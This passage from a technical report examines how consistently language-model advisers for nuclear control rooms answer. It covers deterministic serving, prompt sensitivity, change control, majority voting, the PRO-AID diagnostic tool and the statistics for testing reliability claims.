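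Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, gave both modes a harder test. They varied the batch, how the server splits a long prompt, and whether it reuses calculations stored from an earlier request, then compared the token scores bit for bit. Reuse could matter at shift turnover, because the incoming crew's question may draw on calculations stored for the outgoing crew.

On one Llama model, three of the four deterministic configurations produced matching scores every time. The fourth, SGLang with an alternative calculation routine, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between scores computed while generating a text and scores computed while reading the same text as a prompt. On Gemma 3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, all four configurations had mismatches in every category. A tiny mismatch in scores may not change any words, but it means identical text isn't guaranteed.

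Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved, under stated assumptions, that its scheduling and memory management can't change the scores. Vosti is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely because they depend on the model, the load and the measure of speed. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant routines cut a server's total output by up to 74%, and proposes padding every batch to a fixed shape instead. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests generated 845 tokens a second. Adding one request that had to be deterministic switched the whole batch to the slower routines, and output fell to about 415.

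In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured response times per token of 1.67 to 10.3 times normal in the existing modes. Some of the largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the server could clear them, which a plant with few users could probably avoid. Their own method, Detent, keeps most of the fast routines and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. An answer that usually takes 10 seconds would take roughly 17 to 103 seconds in the existing modes and 10 to 12 with Detent. A crew could tolerate the longer of these waits at shift turnover, but not during a fast transient.

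### When exact repetition is possible

The Nuclear AI Wiki gives a common account of the problem, in which floating-point arithmetic on GPUs "prevents exact reproducibility". That is too strong. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions, but engineers can fix the order. They have achieved exact repetition with:

- the same model files, number format and software version;
- the same type and number of GPUs;
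- the same complete input, including any retrieved passages and earlier conversation;
- temperature zero or a fixed seed; and
- either batch-invariant routines or a simple local set-up without the usual optimisations for serving many users.

Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own GPUs without serving optimisations, and its outputs were deterministic. To regenerate an old answer, an investigator would need the same type of hardware and the same software version. Deterministic operation also helps with requalification, because if engineers change one setting and an answer changes, they know the setting caused it.

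A plant that uses a model through a supplier's online service may control few of these conditions. For instance, GPT-5 didn't let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). A plant that needs exact repetition would probably have to run an open-weight model on its own servers and control every update.

### Scoring wording, diagnosis and action

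Most variation between runs is harmless, but some of it changes the answer. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school maths problems through standard SGLang at three levels of load. With a Qwen model, the text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. With a larger Llama model, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. The Qwen model's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because about as many answers became wrong as became right, so accuracy alone would not reveal the effect of load.

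An AI adviser needs separate consistency scores for its wording, diagnosis and recommended action. For example, engineers might ask the same coolant question ten times and get ten different texts. Eight diagnose a sensor fault; five of these recommend reading the redundant sensors first, and three recommend calling maintenance. The other two texts diagnose a real temperature rise and recommend checking coolant flow.

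| What engineers compare | Results of ten runs | Share giving the most common answer | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 10 different texts | 10% | 0% |
| Diagnosis | 8 sensor fault, 2 real rise | 80% | 64% |
| First action | 5 read sensors, 3 call maintenance, 2 check flow | 50% | 31% |

Ten runs form 45 pairs. Eight runs gave the same diagnosis, which makes 28 agreeing pairs, and the other two agreed with each other, which makes one more. So 29 of the 45 pairs agree on the diagnosis, but only 14 agree on the first action. An engineer who compared only the diagnoses would think the adviser's instructions to the crew were about twice as consistent as they are.

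The easiest score to explain is the share of runs that give the most common answer. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) used this score for healthcare ethics questions, with ten runs per condition. The median across models ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question.

Atil and colleagues use a stricter score, which counts a question as consistent only if every run agrees. GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs on half of a set of college maths questions, but the full text of its responses was never identical across all ten. Newer models still vary between runs. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on clinical questions. On a set that included medical images, all five runs got the same score on 70% to 73% of questions, depending on how the model received its evidence. The runs gave identical sets of answers on only 30% to 42% of questions, partly because the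 model worded the same finding differently from run to run.

A test that requires every run to agree is harder to pass with more runs. If an adviser gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, five runs will contain a disagreement about 41% of the time, and ten runs about 65%. The expected share of disagreeing pairs is 18% in both cases, so engineers can use it to compare tests with different numbers of runs.

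Agreement can also look good by accident. Suppose an adviser answers "sensor fault" in 95% of all runs, whatever the scenario. Two answers picked at random from all those runs would match 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) used Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for this, on diagnoses repeated three times:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

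where P is the observed share of agreeing pairs and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If this adviser's repeated answers to the same scenario agreed 92% of the time, kappa would be only about 0.16.

Automatic text comparison is less useful for advice. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked a model the same 44 questions about a document eight times and scored how similar the texts were, with 1 as the maximum. Factual answers averaged 0.921 and explanations 0.551. A low score may only mean that the model reworded the same conclusion. More seriously, contradictory advice can score high, because "open the valve" and "do not open the valve" are nearly the same text.

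### The same verdict with different orders

Repeated-run tests have paid less attention to the actions AI systems take than to the answers they give. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that order tests and medicines in a simulated hospital record system. They ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs, using two small models at two temperatures.

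At temperature 0.7, the larger model issued at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 its orders varied between runs. In 26 tasks it issued an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, the recorded value, the dose or the substance to be tested changed between runs. The benchmark marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks, so its scores there did not reflect the variation.

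At a temperature of 0.05, the same model issued orders in 21 tasks and varied them in 11. An order was missing in only one of those 11, and no value, dose or substance changed in any of them. At temperature zero, the researchers' local set-up gave identical output on every run, so they left that setting out of the comparison. Both models were small and heavily compressed, and the researchers don't claim that the rates apply to other systems. The study does show that a pass-or-fail score can hide large differences in what an AI system tells people or machines to do.

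Their method would suit a control room. Before the test, engineers would decide what makes two recommendations the same, then reduce each answer to a few fields, such as the equipment, the action, the target value, the order of steps and the time limit. A step missing from one run would count as a difference. They would also need to examine the worst disagreements individually, because an average gives a disagreement over which of two sensors to read first the same weight as one over whether to trip the reactor.

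The test also has to vary whatever will vary in use, such as server load and the seed. If engineers run an adviser in deterministic mode with one seed, they will get the same answer every time and learn nothing about its other likely answers.

### Repeatable but wrong

Agreement between runs is at best a rough guide to accuracy. Atil and colleagues found that models tended to give more consistent answers on tasks where they were more accurate, at least when the prompt included worked examples. But a system can be consistently wrong. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, the smaller model's orders at temperature 0.7 varied in ten tasks, and it failed all ten in every run.

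Deterministic software doesn't correct such errors. Xin and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between SGLang's deterministic mode and their own method, and both scored about the same as the standard software. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output.

Repeated runs of the same question don't show whether the answer would change if the question were worded differently. The outgoing crew might type "Is the coolant temperature rise real?" and the incoming crew "Is that coolant sensor faulty?" These are different inputs to the model, so even a deterministic system may reach different conclusions.

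## Fixed prompts or variable answers

Operators will phrase the same question in different ways, so plant managers need to know how much the wording affects the AI's answer. They also have to decide whether crews are better off with one repeatable answer or with several that may conflict.

### How much wording and layout matter

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after a label. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks, and the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, with a Llama 2 model. The Nuclear AI Wiki's entry *Prompt Engineering* cites only the largest figure, which exaggerates the usual effect. A layout that worked well for one model often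 did not work well for another, so a plant that replaces its model can't assume that the old template will still work.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring methods cause much of the variation between prompts. They put the same questions to seven models using 12 prompt templates. A common scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without reading the answer it would write. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% on a set of science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

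That is good evidence that average accuracy changes little, but a crew asking one question about one reading relies on a single answer. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets. The 12 templates produced either all right or all wrong answers on 73% of the questions, while on the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the answers were all right or all wrong only 52% of the time.

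Language models that act as judges can also be sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini chose the same response under two equivalent judging prompts on only seven of ten questions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between near-identical judging prompts ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.7. Hua and colleagues made their judge's task easier by giving it the correct answer, and its verdicts closely matched those of the human checkers, so their main finding holds up. A plant that uses a language model to score its adviser's free-text advice would still need people to check a sample of the scores.

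More recent work suggests that typing errors matter more than rewording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Brittlebench*, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. The most harmful word-level change (these included typos and extra spaces) lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. In a separate test of word-level changes, having Claude reason step by step reduced the average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal setting. Still, operators are likely to make more typing errors during a fast transient, when they have the least time to notice a bad answer.

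Some of the most alarming evidence is old or thin. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the field and cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, but again for a Llama 2 model. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) describes a case in which reordering a patient's description changed the diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid on the lungs. The case illustrates the problem, but one example from a study of older models is little evidence of how often it happens.

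Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) can separate them because each question has five versions and the model answers each version 30 times. The spread of answers within a version measures repeatability, and the difference between the versions' average answers measures the effect of wording. A plant could do the same with its operators' phrasings of the coolant question.

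### What a plant can lock

Locking part of an adviser means that it changes only after someone has approved, tested and recorded the change.

| Part | How engineers can lock it | Why it may still have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training) | Keep the files on the plant's servers and verify them with a digital fingerprint | A better model appears, or tests reveal a serious fault |
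| System instructions, template and examples | Store the exact text as a controlled document | An instruction turns out to be misleading |
| Sampling settings | Fix the temperature, seed and answer length | Answers prove too long or too repetitive |
| Document index | Search a dated copy of the documents | The plant revises a procedure |
| Software | Record every version and block automatic updates | Someone finds a security flaw |
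| Hardware | Keep the same type and number of GPUs | Parts fail or go out of production |

The document index is probably the hardest part to keep both fixed and correct. If the plant revises a procedure on Monday and updates the index on Friday, the adviser will repeat outdated instructions for four days. *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications* (Sütfeld and Thore, 2025) reports that one Nordic nuclear company stores about four million documents, so revisions are likely to be frequent. An adviser that searched only the current operating procedures would be easier to control than one that searched everything.

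Locking the system instructions fixes their text but doesn't guarantee the model will follow them. According to the wiki's *Prompt Engineering* entry, a strongly worded question or an unusual case can override the instructions. If an adviser must never recommend bypassing a protection signal, the plant has to enforce that rule outside the model.

The plant does not control two important inputs, live data and the operator's wording. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a test facility where operators can ask whether it is safe to increase reactor power. The software adds current measurements and calculated values, such as total power and average heater temperature, to each question, so the model's input can change from one minute to the next. Rounding the measurements would make the inputs match more often, but it could hide the slow drift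 that the crew is asking about.

Designers can use preset questions to reduce variation in wording. An operator would select the sensor and press a button marked "Check this reading", and the software would send the same text every time. For free-text questions, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found that specialist terms and explicit instructions were associated with less variable results across 132,000 prompt variants. "Compare sensor TC-3 with its redundant channels and list the differences" should therefore be safer than "Is that temperature OK?" The evidence is indirect because it doesn't come from control rooms, and the clearest reported gain, a variance reduction of up to 40.7%, was in writing code.

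### Hosted and local models

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier controls the weights, serving software and hardware, along with any hidden instructions or safety filters. It may change any of these to cut costs, fix a security problem or retire an old model, and the product name may stay the same. Some suppliers offer dated versions. Romanou and colleagues, for example, recorded that they used the GPT-5 version of 7 August 2025. A date helps to identify the model, but the servers and the load on them can still change.

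*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial deployments by sending them the same prompts repeatedly. All 14 gave different outputs for at least one repeated prompt, 12 changed at least one assessment label, and 10 changed a label within a single day. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 judged the same document five times in a day, reaching one verdict once, the opposite verdict once, and "cannot determine" three times.

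Hosted models can answer the same question differently even when the supplier hasn't changed them, so a changed answer is poor evidence of an update. To detect an update, engineers would have to repeat a fixed set of questions regularly and look for a shift in the pattern of answers. They might detect it only after operators had used the altered system for days.

Local hosting lets the plant decide when any part of the system changes. It may also be the only option allowed. Sütfeld and Thore interviewed nine employees of Nordic nuclear companies and found that all the companies restricted servers to their own premises and kept traffic between users and servers off the public internet. Their report covers office tools and excludes safety-critical uses, so the rules for a control-room adviser are unlikely to be looser.

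The model's licence can be an obstacle too. Llama 2's terms prohibit use in "nuclear industries or applications", while common licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 contain no such ban. A plant that runs its own model also needs staff who can maintain it, and it can choose only from models whose weights are available.

### The change-control record

Even a small formatting change to the adviser's template, such as replacing dashes with bullet points, may change a language model's answers. The wiki's *Prompt Engineering* entry recommends a new evaluation after such changes, and Hua and colleagues' finding that 27% of questions were sensitive to the template supports this advice. The change record should show what changed, why, who approved it, which tests engineers repeated and how the answers differed. It should also identify the last approved version so that the plant can return to it.

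The plant also needs a log of each use of the adviser. For every answer, it should contain:

- the time, the user's role and the identifier of the approved configuration;
- the operator's exact question and any earlier conversation that the model received;
- the live measurements that the software added, with their timestamps;
- the full text of the retrieved passages, because a file name may later point to a revised document;
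- the seed, and any answers that the software generated but didn't display; and
- the answer word for word, as it appeared on the screen.

Engineers can also test whether the record is complete by rerunning the question deterministically and comparing the new answer with the logged one. If the two differ, the record is missing part of the configuration or input.

For example, an investigator may want to know why the outgoing crew dismissed the coolant reading. The log could show that the model received a temperature measurement two minutes old, or that it retrieved a maintenance note about a different sensor. A summary such as "AI advised sensor fault" would omit these details. The log wouldn't show whether the operator believed the advice, so investigators would still have to interview the crew.

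### One bad scenario in ten, or one bad run in ten

Two hypothetical advisers illustrate the case for and against locking. Both face the same ten scenarios equally often and are right 90% of the time. The locked adviser is always right on nine scenarios and always wrong on the tenth, a slow coolant leak that it mistakes for a drifting sensor. The variable adviser has a 90% chance of being right each time, whatever the scenario.

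Romanou and colleagues' method of separating two sources of variation makes the difference precise. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The variance of the scores is then the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between scenarios + average variance within a scenario.

Each adviser has a total variance of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). The locked adviser's variance is all between scenarios, because repeating a scenario never changes the result, while the variable adviser's is all within scenarios, because no scenario is harder than another.

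The locked adviser's fault is much easier to deal with once someone knows about it. If the test set includes a slow leak, a single run exposes the error. Engineers can then block the adviser from answering that kind of question, and trainers can teach crews to check for leaks themselves. But a crew told that the variable adviser is wrong one time in ten has no reason to check one answer more carefully than another.

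A fault missing from the test set can stay hidden in the locked adviser. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran three models five times per condition, and their scores had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.6 points. A model with scores this stable can still be consistently wrong on particular questions. If the locked adviser's diagnosis is wrong, a crew that doubts it and asks again gets the same answer, which may look like confirmation. With the variable adviser, the second answer would differ from a wrong first answer 90% of the time.

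The problem grows when many plants share one adviser. If 20 reactors use the locked adviser and each develops a slow leak at some point, all 20 crews get the wrong diagnosis. With the variable adviser, an average of two crews would get the wrong diagnosis, and the chance that all 20 would is negligible. The shared fault is a common-cause failure, so a second crew or a neighbouring plant that consults the same system will get the same wrong answer. However, the first plant to discover the fault can warn the other 19, while operators of the variable adviser might treat each error as an isolated lapse.

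Buying models from different suppliers may not prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A plant would have to test for shared errors directly, because the supplier's name is a poor guide to them.

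In practice, neither adviser would behave so simply. A locked system that takes free-text questions might recognise the leak under one wording and miss it under another. Its fault would then be harder to find in tests and harder to teach than the example suggests.

### Majority voting

Software could query the variable adviser three times and show the diagnosis that at least two runs give. All three runs are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³), and exactly two are right another 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a single run.

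That figure assumes that the runs' errors are independent, meaning that one wrong run doesn't make another more likely. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, which breaks this assumption. Suppose the adviser is right 98% of the time on nine scenarios and 18% of the time on the slow leak, so its mean accuracy is still 90%. Taking the majority answer from three runs raises accuracy to 99.9% on the nine easy scenarios but lowers it to 8.6% on the leak, which is the dangerous case. Overall accuracy is 90.7%, barely better than a single run.

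*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between them. In the example with the difficult leak, ρ is 0.64, so three runs are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than 1.6. With more and more runs, accuracy approaches the share of scenarios on which the right answer is the most common one. Here that is nine in ten.

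Voting does work on some tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites earlier work in which voting raised accuracy on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. Wrong calculations in maths tend to produce many different answers, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. The coolant question has only two possible answers, "sensor fault" and "real rise", so all the wrong votes go to the same one.

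Polling different models has a similar limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority often picked a shared wrong answer.

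Instead of requiring a majority, the software could warn the crew if even one of three runs diagnoses a real temperature rise, since missing one may be much worse than checking a healthy sensor. If each run is 90% accurate and errors are independent, this rule would miss 0.1% of real rises but give a false warning for 27.1% of sensor faults. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models to choose such thresholds based on how serious each type of error is. Its results show that shared errors can change which threshold is best, so one calculated by assuming independence may not be the best for a plant.

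A plant can also lock the configuration and still generate several answers. Deterministic software run with three recorded seeds could give three different answers, then repeat those three whenever someone asks the same question. The crew would see any disagreement, and investigators could reproduce it. This combines the main benefits of both advisers, but three matching answers could still be wrong.

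### PRO-AID: physics diagnoses, the language model explains

Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has taken a middle course with PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool for nuclear plants. A physics-based program finds the fault, and a language model explains the finding. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, describe how it works:

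1. Engineers build a model of the fault-free system from equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy.
2. The program puts the sensor readings into each equation and calculates the difference between the two sides, called the residual.
3. When a residual is too large to be measurement noise, the program treats it as a symptom of a fault.
4. Each fault produces its own pattern of residuals, so the program can work backwards from the pattern to the fault.
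5. The language model receives the results, along with a description of the sensors and equations, and answers the operator's questions about them.

In a heat exchanger with the same flow of liquid through both sides and no heat losses, the cold side should warm by 100°C if the hot side cools from 300°C to 200°C. If the sensor at the hot outlet starts reading 10°C too high, the hot side appears to cool by only 90°C while the cold side still warms by 100°C, so the equation no longer balances. If that outlet really were 10°C warmer, less heat would reach the cold side, which would also warm by only 90°C once conditions settled, and the equation would still balance. Operators can use this physical difference to answer the question that divided the two crews at shift turnover.

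The published test used a similar fault. Staff at Argonne's liquid sodium test loop added 10°C to the output of one temperature sensor at a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals became large enough to count as symptoms, and their pattern matched a fault in that sensor. GPT-4 named the correct sensor, listed the equations involved and explained why other faults didn't fit.

This shows that the idea can work, but the test was small. Dave and colleagues report one artificial fault and a handful of sample answers, but no repeated runs, error rate for the explanations or results with operators. Argonne National Laboratory says that PRO-AID has since been used in full-scope simulator studies with nuclear operators and in work with data from two US utilities, but its web page gives no performance figures.

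The explanation is the most obvious thing that can still vary, since *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* reports low repeatability for explanations. In PRO-AID, a preset function fixes the operator's wording for reporting the fault, but the wording can vary when the operator uses a separate function to ask free-text questions. An operator can also save earlier answers in the model's context, where they may influence later ones.

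The division of labour isn't complete either. A third function calculates statistics for one sensor and has GPT-4 interpret them. For a healthy sensor, GPT-4 wrote that the readings were becoming less consistent and then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but the model made that judgment itself, and another run could interpret the same statistics differently. When GPT-4 explained which of the faults F1 to F9 it had ruled out, it left out F5 as well as the diagnosed fault, F6. The paper doesn't explain why F5 is missing, and an operator reading the answer couldn't tell whether the omission was an error.

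A safer design would have ordinary software show PRO-AID's diagnosis and the residuals directly, with the language model's explanation underneath. A bad explanation could still mislead the crew, but it couldn't replace the diagnosis on the screen.

The physics-based tool, PRO-AID, also needs change control. According to Argonne, it recalibrates its parameters during operation, so the same readings might produce a different diagnosis months later. It also uses an image-reading AI model to draft its input file from piping drawings. If that model misread a connection and nobody noticed, the error would carry into every later diagnosis. Engineers would need to check the input file against the drawings and log the parameters used for each diagnosis.

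### Which choice suits which task

A locked system is clearly better for finding a procedure or an equipment limit. Only one passage is correct, and the software can show it word for word next to its revision number. Varying the answer adds nothing, and an error in a locked answer is easy to correct once someone finds it.

Crews also need a single shared answer at shift handover, but the best way to provide it is to save the outgoing crew's answer and show it to the incoming crew with the time it was given and the data it was based on. If the incoming crew asks again, the software should display both answers and highlight any difference in the diagnosis or recommended action. Both crews would still have to check the redundant sensors, because the saved answer may be wrong.

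When the plant has good physics models and enough sensors, PRO-AID's approach suits diagnosis better than a locked or variable language model. It doesn't help with faults that the equations and sensors can't distinguish. For those faults and for unfamiliar events, several language model answers generated from recorded seeds can help a technical advisor think of causes the crew has missed. The software should list every distinct cause instead of taking a vote, since the useful suggestion may appear only once. The list takes time to read, so it suits a slow drift or a review after the event. In a fast transient, the crew should rely on its qualified instruments and emergency procedures.

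## How many tests a reliability claim needs

Before installing an adviser for any of these tasks, a plant would want evidence for a claim such as "it gives a wrong diagnosis less than once in 100 questions". The number of tests needed depends on how low the claimed rate is, how many failures occur, and how many different situations the tests cover.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose an adviser has a fixed probability *p* of failing any one test, and that one result doesn't affect the next. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want at most a 5% risk of accepting an adviser this bad choose n so that

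(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, with α = 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 tests. For illustration, we assume in the last column of the table that an expert needs half an hour to check each answer.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Expert time |
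|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | About 150 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 1,500 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 15,000 hours |

The rule of three approximates this number as 3/p. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies the formula to laser-based object detection and treats the result as a minimum, because any failure raises the number of tests needed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same 299 for tests for harmful language model outputs.

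A system that passes every test may still fail sometimes. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), software that made language models correct their own engineering designs succeeded in all 604 cases, but the 95% upper limit on its failure rate was about 0.5%.

An adviser that meets the claim can also fail the test. One that errs once in 200 questions, which is half the error rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. One that errs once in 1,000 has a 74% chance. A supplier that wants a high chance of passing therefore needs an adviser far better than its claim, or a longer test that allows a few failures.

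### After the first failure

If the adviser fails once in 299 tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.6%, up from 1% with no failures. Supporting the 1% limit takes 473 tests with one failure, or 628 with two.

Engineers have to choose one of these plans before they start testing. Suppose they plan 299 tests, see one failure, and extend the plan to 473 tests. An adviser that fails on 1 in 100 questions then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

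They also can't carry on counting after fixing the fault and deleting the failure from the record. The repaired adviser is a different system, and the repair may have introduced new faults, so strictly the count starts again at zero.

### Exact intervals for small test sets

Many plants will have far fewer than 299 scenarios with known answers. Suppose an adviser gets 2 of 50 wrong, an observed failure rate of 4%. There are several ways to calculate a 95% interval for its true failure rate:

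| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −1.4% | 9.4% |
| Wilson score | 1.1% | 13.5% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Bayesian, all failure rates equally likely beforehand | 1.2% | 13.5% |

The exact method sets the lower limit at the failure rate that would produce at least this many failures 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit at the rate that would produce at most this many 2.5% of the time. The normal approximation assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Here its lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a failure rate, and its upper limit is too low. The second error is more dangerous for a plant because it understates how often the adviser could fail. With 50 right answers out of 50, the approximation would put the failure rate at exactly zero, with no margin of error.

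Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation for language model tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated thousands of test results with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did better.

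Bowyer and colleagues prefer these two to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. The extra width matters when comparing chatbots, but a slightly wide interval is acceptable for a safety claim because the exact method guarantees the confidence level.

### Repeated runs are not new scenarios

Running each of those 50 scenarios 20 times gives 1,000 results, but it doesn't give the evidence of 1,000 scenarios. An adviser that misses a slow coolant leak once will probably miss it again. The usual correction is the one that applies to correlated votes:

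effective sample size = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full. If it is 1, as with a deterministic adviser, only the number of scenarios counts.

With 100 scenarios, 20 runs each and a ρ of 0.8, the 2,000 runs are equivalent to 2,000 / 16.2, or about 123 independent tests. One run per scenario would count as 100, so the other 1,900 runs add the equivalent of about 23. No number of runs per scenario could raise the total above 125.

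If the adviser passed all 2,000 runs, an engineer who ignored the correlation would claim a failure rate below 0.15%. The effective sample size supports a limit of only about 2.4%. Also, ρ can't be estimated from a perfect score, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count only the 100 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 3%.

A few repeated runs are still worthwhile. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so ρ is one third. Two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier. In a true-or-false test with the same spread of difficulty, setting the temperature to zero removes the variance between runs but triples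 the variance between questions.

Different scenarios can also be related, as when an engineer writes ten by changing the size of one leak. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with a small maths model and sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, but among coding tasks from the same software project it was only about 0.04, so a plant can't rely on a correlation measured in another field.

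But it could estimate the correlation from a small pilot or from tests of an earlier adviser. Qiu used 15 of the original maths questions to predict that using ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure was 3.52. Both figures are medians over repeated trials, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

Statisticians often use clustered standard errors for groups of related questions, to allow for the correlation within each group. On one reading test, Miller found that these were three times as large as the ordinary ones. Software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates them. Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups, though, and Bowyer and colleagues found them unreliable on small test sets. Even with them, a hundred scenarios based on three types of fault are a poor basis for any general claim.

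### Right once or right every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways that can give very different impressions. A scenario counts as a success under the first score, often written pass@k, if at least one of k runs is right, and under the stricter pass^k only if all k runs are.

The two hypothetical advisers from the discussion of locked prompts, each right 90% of the time, show the difference over five runs:

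| | At least one of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| Locked adviser, always wrong on one scenario in ten | 90% | 90% |
| Variable adviser, 90% right on every scenario | 99.999% | 59% |

A supplier could use the first score to advertise the variable adviser as almost perfect. That score is fair for brainstorming, where one good suggestion is enough. When the crew sees a diagnosis only once, the single-run failure rate matters most, and the stricter score shows how often the crew could have received a worse diagnosis.

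Language models still do poorly at being right every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and tried each task five times. The paper scores consistency on each task as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures score 1, while four successes and one failure score 0.36.

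Consistency was low across all the models tested, and overall reliability had improved only slightly in two years, while accuracy had risen much more. The tasks involved web research and customer service, so the scores don't transfer to control rooms, but AI systems used there probably also have a gap between being able to solve a task and solving it every time.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting how often all repeated trials succeed. The zero-failure rule can be applied to this measure if each scenario counts as one test. If an adviser gets all five runs right on each of 299 independent scenarios, the result supports the claim that fewer than 1% of scenarios would produce any wrong answer in five runs.

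### The limits of testing software

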